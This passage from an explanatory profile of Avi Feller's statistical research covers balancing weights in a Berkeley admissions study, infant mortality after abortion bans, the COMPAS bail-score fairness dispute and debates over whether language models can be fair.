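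The traditional remedy is to estimate each applicant's probability of sending a letter, then weight those who sent none by their odds of sending one. An applicant who sent no letter would get a weight of 4 if their probability was 0.8, and 0.25 if it was 0.2. This works in very large samples if the probabilities are right, but it left the Berkeley groups poorly matched. Balancing weights are chosen directly to make the groups alike, without estimating the probabilities first.

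A match across all applicants is not enough to compare effects between subgroups. Suppose the applicants who sent letters form two equally large groups, with average grades of 3.9 and 3.5, and the weighted comparison applicants average 3.7 in both. The overall averages match, but the letters would seem to help the first group and hurt the second even if they did nothing. Ben-Michael, Feller and Rothstein therefore required an exact match overall and the closest possible match within each of 41 small groups, defined by background, predicted chance of admission, first reader's score and college. They allowed no negative weights. About two-thirds of the applicants without letters received a weight of practically zero because they were too different from those who had sent them.

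Letters raised the chance of admission by an estimated 5 percentage points among applicants who sent them. The effect was very small for those whose predicted chance was below 5 percent and larger for those close to the borderline.

The results for disadvantaged applicants are less clear. Berkeley's "under-represented minority" category included low-income students, first-generation students and those at low-performing schools, as well as certain racial and ethnic groups. The estimated effect was 4.5 points for this group and 6.2 for everyone else, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among applicants with a predicted chance of admission between 5 and 20 percent, however, the estimates were higher for the under-represented group. Its overall figure is lower mainly because more of its members had little chance of admission with or without a letter. The study does not confirm the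 critics' fear that letters would hurt disadvantaged applicants who sent them, but its estimates are too imprecise to show which group gained more.

These estimates assume that, among applicants with the same first score and similar records, sending a letter was as good as random. About a quarter of those invited did not send one. If those who did were better organised, or had teachers who knew them well, they might have done better anyway. Feller and his coauthors calculated that a hidden difference would have to predict admission about as well as their index of grades, test scores and school data to change the conclusions. The index is a strong predictor. Given one admitted and one rejected applicant, neither with a letter, it ranks the admitted one higher 92 percent of the time. Separately, the university had rescored 10,000 applications without the letters, and this gave broadly similar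 results.

The limited number of places is a harder problem to dismiss. The authors considered its effect negligible because 6,874 students were admitted. But 5 percent of 11,143 is about 560 places, or 8 percent of all admissions. If those places went to applicants with letters instead of applicants without them, the comparison group did worse than it would have without the pilot, and 5 points is an overestimate.

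### When weighting and regression are the same thing

Ben-Michael, Feller and Rothstein also combined the weights from their letters study with an outcome model, as they had done for Kansas. Statisticians like such combinations because, in large samples, the estimate is right if either the weights or the model is right. *Augmented balancing weights as linear regression* (Bruns-Smith, Dukes, Feller and Ogburn, 2023) showed that many of these two-part methods give exactly the same answer as one linear regression.

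The three invented states show how this happens. Suppose a researcher starts with the penalised slope of 0.75. The untreated states average 45 before the cut and 48.5 after it, so for a state that started at 52 the model predicts 48.5 + 0.75 × 7 = 53.75. The model's predictions for the untreated states are 3.75 too low for state A and 3.75 too high for state B. The researcher then corrects for these errors using the weights that match the treated state exactly, 1.2 and −0.2. This adds 1.2 × 3.75 + (−0.2) × (−3.75) = 5.25 and brings the prediction to 59. Ordinary regression with no penalty, whose slope is 1.5, also predicts 59, so starting from the penalised model made no difference.

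If the weights close only half of the gap between 45 and 52, the result is the same as using a slope of 1.125, halfway between 0.75 and 1.5. In general, the two-part estimate equals the estimate from a regression whose coefficients mix the penalised and ordinary ones, in proportions set by the penalty on the weights.

This result holds when both parts are linear in the characteristics the researcher uses. These characteristics can be complicated functions of the raw data, so the result also covers some machine learning methods. The main version of the result applies only to weights that are allowed to be negative, which excludes the weights in the letters study.

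Software often chooses the penalty on the weights automatically, and can set it to zero. The estimate is then plain regression, but a researcher may believe it has two layers of protection. Bruns-Smith and colleagues found that automatic selection set the penalty to zero in a job-training dataset from 1986 that statisticians often use to test new methods. After simulations in 36 settings, they suggested using the same penalty for the weights and the regression.

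### Abortion bans and infant mortality

Feller, Ben-Michael and Stuart also worked on the two award-winning papers on US abortion bans. One of them, *US Abortion Bans and Infant Mortality* (Gemmill, Franks and colleagues, 2025), used national birth and death records from 2012 to 2023. It covered 14 states that banned abortion completely or after about six weeks of pregnancy, according to HealthDay's *States That Adopted Abortion Bans Have Higher Infant Mortality* (2025).

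The researchers estimated that these states would have had 5.93 infant deaths per 1,000 live births without the bans. The actual rate was 6.26, which is 5.6 percent higher, or about one additional death for every 3,000 births. Contemporary OB/GYN (2025) reported totals of 478 excess infant deaths and, from the companion study on fertility, 22,180 excess births.

More births alone would raise the number of infant deaths but not the number per 1,000 births, so the pregnancies, the families or their care must also have been different. Part of the reason may be that the bans led more women to continue pregnancies in which the fetus had a serious abnormality, since the relative increase was larger for deaths from congenital conditions. It was also larger among Black infants, whose mortality was already above average.

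Separate research supports this pattern. Ohio State University's *U.S. infant mortality increased 7% in months following Dobbs* (2024) describes a national analysis by Maria Gallo and Parvati Singh of the months after the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022. They found a 10 percent increase in deaths among babies with genetic or chromosomal disorders. The 7 percent increase in overall infant mortality is for the whole country, not just the states with bans, so it is not a direct check on the 5.6 percent.

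The study's weakest point is how much its result depends on one state. Zurowska reported in *Abortion Bans Linked to 5.6% Increase in Infant Mortality in the US* that Texas had a dominant influence on the overall estimate. This is unsurprising, since Texas has far more births than the other states with bans, and it restricted abortion in 2021, before the Supreme Court's decision. The study therefore has less independent evidence than its count of 14 states suggests. If something else raised infant mortality in Texas at about the same time, such as a bad winter for respiratory infections, the estimate would include that effect, just as the Kansas estimate could include the effect of the drought.

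Much of the same team then studied deaths among mothers in *Abortion Bans and Maternal, Pregnancy-Related, and Pregnancy-Associated Mortality in 14 US States* (Bell, Franks and colleagues, 2026). This was harder because such deaths are much rarer than infant deaths, and the team notes "substantial measurement challenges" in the paper's subtitle.

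## Writing on algorithmic fairness, from bail decisions to language models

In 2016 Feller began publishing on computer programs that advise judges. After an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant can go home until trial, and many judges consult a risk score. One of these scores, COMPAS, made by the Michigan company Northpointe, rates defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. It uses more than 100 factors, including age and criminal history but not race.

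In May 2016 ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against black defendants, and Northpointe disputed its analysis. Feller and three co-authors took up the dispute that October in *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased*, an article for the Washington Post (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2016). They reanalysed ProPublica's data on about 5,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida. His co-authors were all at Stanford, Sam Corbett-Davies and Emma Pierson as doctoral students in computer science and Sharad Goel as an assistant professor.

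### How both sides could be right

Northpointe defended COMPAS as calibrated, meaning that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate whatever their group. Among defendants who scored 7, 60 percent of white and 61 percent of black defendants reoffended. ProPublica looked at the false positive rate. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had flagged 42 percent of black defendants and 22 percent of white defendants as medium or high risk (a score of 5 or more).

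Both sets of figures are correct. Black defendants reoffended more often (52 percent against 39) and COMPAS flagged more of them (58 percent against 33). These percentages imply roughly the following counts:

| Out of 100 defendants in each group | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, reoffended | 38 | 20 |
| Flagged, did not reoffend | 20 | 13 |
| Not flagged, reoffended | 14 | 19 |
| Not flagged, did not reoffend | 28 | 48 |

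A flag meant nearly the same thing in both groups, since about 65 percent of flagged black defendants and 60 percent of flagged white defendants reoffended. The false positive rate also depends on how many people get a flag and how many never reoffend:

false positive rate = share flagged × share of flagged people who do not reoffend ÷ share of all people who do not reoffend

For black defendants this is 0.58 × 0.35 ÷ 0.48 = 0.42, and for white defendants 0.33 × 0.40 ÷ 0.61 = 0.22.

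Perfect calibration would not have closed the gap in false positive rates. Suppose exactly 60 percent of flagged defendants and 30 percent of the others reoffended in both groups. Each group's overall reoffense rate would then depend on the share of its members who were flagged. For the overall rates to be 52 percent among black defendants and 39 percent among white defendants, COMPAS would have to flag 73 percent of black defendants and 30 percent of white defendants. The false positive rates would be 61 percent for black defendants and 20 percent for white defendants. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved that this conflict holds generally, except in special cases such as when both groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect.

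Corbett-Davies and colleagues found it hard to call a rule fair if a score of 7 meant different things for different races. But they thought that, given ProPublica's figures, courts were obliged to look for alternatives, such as replacing money bail with electronic monitoring, so that a wrong prediction would no longer put anyone in jail.

### What a fairness rule costs

The four were joined by Aziz Huq, a legal scholar at the University of Chicago, for a paper that put a number on the conflict. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, started from a formula for the benefit of any rule for detaining people:

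u(d, c) = E[Y·d(X)] − c·E[d(X)] = E[d(X)·(p − c)]

E is the average over all defendants, and X is what the court knows about a defendant. The rule d(X) is 1 if the court detains the defendant and 0 if it does not. Y is 1 if the defendant would commit a violent crime if released, and p is the probability that Y is 1 given X. The constant c is the number of violent crimes considered as bad as detaining one person.

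If c is 0.2, preventing one violent crime justifies detaining five people. Detaining someone with a 30 percent risk adds 0.1 to the total, and detaining someone with a 10 percent risk subtracts 0.1. The best rule is therefore to detain everyone whose risk is above 20 percent, whatever their race.

This single threshold generally produces unequal false positive rates. To equalise them while detaining the same number of people, a court has to raise the threshold for the group with the higher rate and lower it for the other. If the thresholds were 20 percent for black defendants and 10 percent for white ones, the court would release a black defendant with a 15 percent risk and detain a white defendant with the same risk.

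A court could also equalise the rates without thresholds, for instance by releasing some high-risk people at random, but the paper proves that this is always worse. Suppose a rule detains ten people in one group with a 10 percent risk and releases 18 with a 50 percent risk. Nine of the ten would not have offended. If the court instead detains the 18 and releases the ten, it still detains nine people who would not have offended, but it prevents nine crimes instead of one. Detaining eight more people counts as a loss of 8c, which is less than the gain of eight prevented crimes because c is below 1.

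To estimate the cost in practice, the team used data on 3,377 Broward County defendants and trained its own model to predict arrests for violent crime within two years. The model did not use race and was slightly more accurate than COMPAS. Every rule had to detain 30 percent of defendants, about the share that COMPAS rated medium or high risk for violence. The team compared three group fairness criteria with the single threshold:

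| Criterion | What must be equal across races | Detainees who are low risk | Rise in violent crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Share detained | 17% | 9% |
| Predictive equality | False positive rate | 14% | 7% |
| Conditional statistical parity | Share detained among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

"Low risk" describes people who would have been released under the single threshold. Out of 1,000 defendants, under statistical parity, judges would jail about 51 such people and release 51 riskier ones. The last column is the estimated increase in violent crime by released defendants.

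The single threshold detained 40 percent of black defendants and 18 percent of white defendants, with false positive rates of 32 and 14 percent, respectively. Such gaps could remain even if both groups had the same average risk, because one group could still have a larger share of high-risk people above the threshold.

Any binding fairness rule must score worse on this formula because the single threshold maximises it. The formula treats every violent crime as equally bad and every detention as equally harmful, and it ignores long-term effects. Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge that jailing a child's only carer does more harm than jailing someone without children. They lean towards the single threshold partly because race-specific thresholds would probably face strict scrutiny, the toughest test American courts apply under the Constitution's equal protection clause.

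They also warn that arrests are an imperfect measure of crime. If police patrol black neighbourhoods more heavily, black defendants may be arrested more often than white defendants who commit the same offences, and the data will understate the risk from white defendants. They consider this problem less serious for violent crime, where the racial mix of people arrested is consistent with victims' reports.

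Calibration also doesn't prove that a score is fair. In their example, 20 percent of defendants of each race reoffend, and a court detains anyone with a risk above 30 percent. A dishonest designer uses criminal records to sort black defendants into groups with risks of 10, 20 and 40 percent, but ignores the records of white defendants and gives them all 20 percent. Every score is calibrated, yet the court detains only black defendants. The team had no evidence that anyone had done this deliberately, but carelessness could have a similar effect. Outsiders can't rule that out without seeing how the score works, and Northpointe kept the details of COMPAS secret.

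### An error in the data and a conflicting result

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, pointed out a mistake in ProPublica's data. The arrest records ended around 1 April 2016, so nobody scored after 1 April 2014 could be followed for two years. ProPublica had dropped the people in this group who had not reoffended but kept 998 who had. Without those 998, the two-year reoffending rate falls from 51 to 43 percent for black defendants and from 39 to 30 percent for white defendants.

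The Post article's figures of 52 and 39 percent are therefore probably 8 or 9 points too high, although the gap between them hardly changes. The false positive rates in Barenstein's data stay at 44.8 and 23.5 percent, because they count only people who did not reoffend, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. Northpointe's defence is slightly weaker, because the share of flagged defendants who reoffended falls less for black defendants (from 63 to 55 percent) than for white defendants (from 59 to 49 percent).

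The 2017 estimates probably have the same problem. Corbett-Davies and colleagues included anyone arrested for a violent crime within two years, but included others only if they had spent two years free without such an arrest. Barenstein notes that ProPublica's violent-crime data share the error but does not recalculate the 4 to 9 percent estimate. The extra reoffenders inflate violent crime under both rules being compared, so the error may partly cancel out. The team published its data and code, so other researchers can check this.

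Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, of Carnegie Mellon, raised a different challenge when they found almost no trade-off between fairness and accuracy. In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (2020), they studied four ways of allocating scarce help: mental health outreach to people at risk of returning to jail in Kansas, housing inspections in San Jose, support for students at risk of dropping out in El Salvador, and assistance for crowdfunded school projects. They set a separate threshold for each group to equalise recall, the share of people in need whom a programme reaches. In Kansas, recall had been 40 to 100 percent higher for white people than for black people, and the adjustment made it about equal. In all four cases, precision, the share of those selected who were in need, changed by no more than 1 percentage point.

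None of these programmes detains anyone, and the researchers say false positives matter more for punitive decisions such as denying bail. The programmes were also more selective. In El Salvador the model chose 10,000 of about 300,000 students, or 3 percent, compared with 30 percent of defendants in Broward County. Rodolfa and colleagues suggest people just above and just below such a high cut-off are about equally likely to need help, so little is lost by swapping some of them. They expect larger trade-offs where resources are less scarce.

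The two teams also measured the trade-off differently, so their results may be closer than they look. Suppose that 150 of 1,000 defendants would commit a violent crime and a court detains 300 people, including 90 of the 150. If precision falls from 30 to 29 percent, the court detains 87 of the 150 instead, and the number of released defendants who commit a violent crime rises 5 percent, from 60 to 63. A change that Rodolfa and colleagues would call negligible could therefore be as large as the ones in the Broward County table.

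### Outcomes that judges' decisions hide

The 2017 formula depends on what each defendant would do if released, but court records can't include this for people who stayed in jail. This is the same missing potential outcome problem that appears in Feller's work on policy evaluation. Comparisons of released and detained people are confounded because judges choose whom to release.

*Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Jung, Feller and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of how incomplete bail records can mislead an algorithm. Out of 100 defendants, 40 are young men with a 20 percent risk of missing court if released without bail, 10 are young women with a 5 percent risk, and 50 are older people with a 10 percent risk. Judges demand bail from the young men and release everyone else. If the records include age but not sex, young people seem to have a 5 percent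 risk instead of their true average of 17 percent, because the only ones released were women. An algorithm trained on these records would release young people and demand bail from older people, even though young people are more likely on average to miss court.

The team, which again included Goel, studied 165,055 nonviolent cases from a large city. Judges had released 69 percent of the defendants without bail, and 15 percent of those missed a court date, as did 9 percent of those who had to pay bail. The researchers wanted to predict how many would miss court if judges followed an algorithm instead. They added to their model a hidden trait, such as a defendant's demeanour, that could affect both the judge's decision and the chance of missing court. They then used a Bayesian analysis to average over many possible strengths of the trait's effects, which produced a range of predictions. The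 range was wider for algorithms whose decisions differed more from the judges' decisions. Even so, some algorithms would probably have led to more releases and fewer missed court dates.

Jung and colleagues also found that hidden information distorts the ranking of defendants less than it distorts their estimated risks. They proved that the ranking of groups is correct if judges release everyone below a fixed level of risk and the risks within each group follow bell curves with the same spread. The example with young men and women breaks the second condition, because their risks differ so much. In simulations where the researchers hid most of the recorded characteristics, algorithms trained only on released defendants did almost as well as those trained on all defendants.

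This helps a court that wants to detain a fixed share of defendants, since it needs only the ranking, but a court that wants to detain everyone above a 20 percent risk needs the risks themselves. In the simulations, the team also hid only recorded information, so the results can't show how much judges learn from things nobody wrote down. The team admits that every method of this kind relies on assumptions that no data can test.

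### Can a language model be fair?

A bail algorithm makes one kind of prediction about one court's defendants, while people use the same large language model to screen job applicants, edit emails and answer medical questions. Feller co-wrote *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (2024, revised 2025) with lead author Jacy Reese Anthis, Kristian Lum, Michael Ekstrand and Chenhao Tan. They argue, on four grounds, that existing definitions of fairness can't cover all these uses.

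Under one definition, a system is fair if it is never given sensitive information such as gender. A bank can delete the gender column from a table of loan applicants, but nobody can delete gender or nationality from the text used to train a language model. If a story says that Alice found a trip to South America easy because she was raised in Portugal, removing Portugal also removes the hint that she went to Brazil. Models can also infer an author's age, location or gender from writing that never states them.

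Another is about the people who produce information. A search engine can try to give similar websites similar exposure, and a chatbot that recommends coffee shops in San Francisco can do the same for the shops. But if someone asks how to roast coffee beans and the chatbot answers from what it learned on websites, those sites may get no visitors, so equal exposure is easy to achieve but doesn't help the producers.

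The argument closest to Feller's bail papers is that group fairness depends on context. Equalising false positive rates in Broward County requires a known population, a single outcome and a list of groups to compare, and a general-purpose model has none of these. Its uses also have conflicting requirements. A lender may want a model to ignore gender, but a doctor may need it to consider sex or pregnancy. Removing the information for one use can make the model worse for the other, and the authors know of no reliable way to remove it only where it should be ignored.

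Combining fair systems does not guarantee a fair result. Suppose two hiring models each approve 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women, and an employer interviews only people whom both approve. If the models approve the same 50 men but different women, the employer interviews 50 men and no women. Companies often combine models, for example when a chatbot writes the instructions for an image generator.

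These arguments are weaker than the title suggests. Anthis and colleagues say that their claims "were not developed mathematically" and that new definitions of fairness might avoid the problems. The COMPAS conflict follows from arithmetic and will hold for any imperfect score when groups reoffend at different rates. Much of the case against fair language models instead concerns what developers could do with the methods of 2025. The authors cite a proof that no useful model can be fair for every possible population, but a model might still be fair enough for the populations that actually use it. They leave open how closely a model could meet each criterion in practice.

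Their proposals therefore aim for improvements in particular settings. They want developers to share data on how people use their models, and researchers to test for specific harms in specific uses instead of relying on general bias benchmarks. There are too many uses to test by hand, so they also suggest using AI to simulate users and grade answers, though the grading AI may itself be biased.

Tests with real users have a statistical problem that Feller worked on separately. Many users never rate the answers they get, and those who do may not be typical. Zeng, Arbour and colleagues (2025) study how to estimate a model's average rating anyway in *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation*. Their estimate averages the following over all answers, rated or not:

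predicted rating + (actual rating − predicted rating) ÷ probability of a rating

The second part applies only to answers that users rated. Suppose a model answers 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones. Users rate 40 of the easy answers, at an average of 4.5 out of 5, and 10 of the hard ones, at an average of 2.5. The plain average of the 50 ratings is 4.1. If the unrated answers are as good as the rated ones of the same difficulty, the true average is 3.5. The formula gives 3.5 if either the predictions or the probabilities are right. It works much like the two-part estimates Feller used for Kansas and for letters of recommendation.

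Ratings from the same person also tend to be alike. If 50 users each rate 20 answers and each user always gives the same score, the 1,000 ratings contain only 50 independent pieces of information, and the true margin of error is about 4.5 times what a standard formula gives. Zeng and colleagues worked out how to calculate the correct margin however similar each user's ratings are, provided no single user supplies too many of them. The method still assumes that the recorded data explain who leaves a rating. If annoyed users close the window without rating, and the data contain no sign of their annoyance, the estimated average will be too high.
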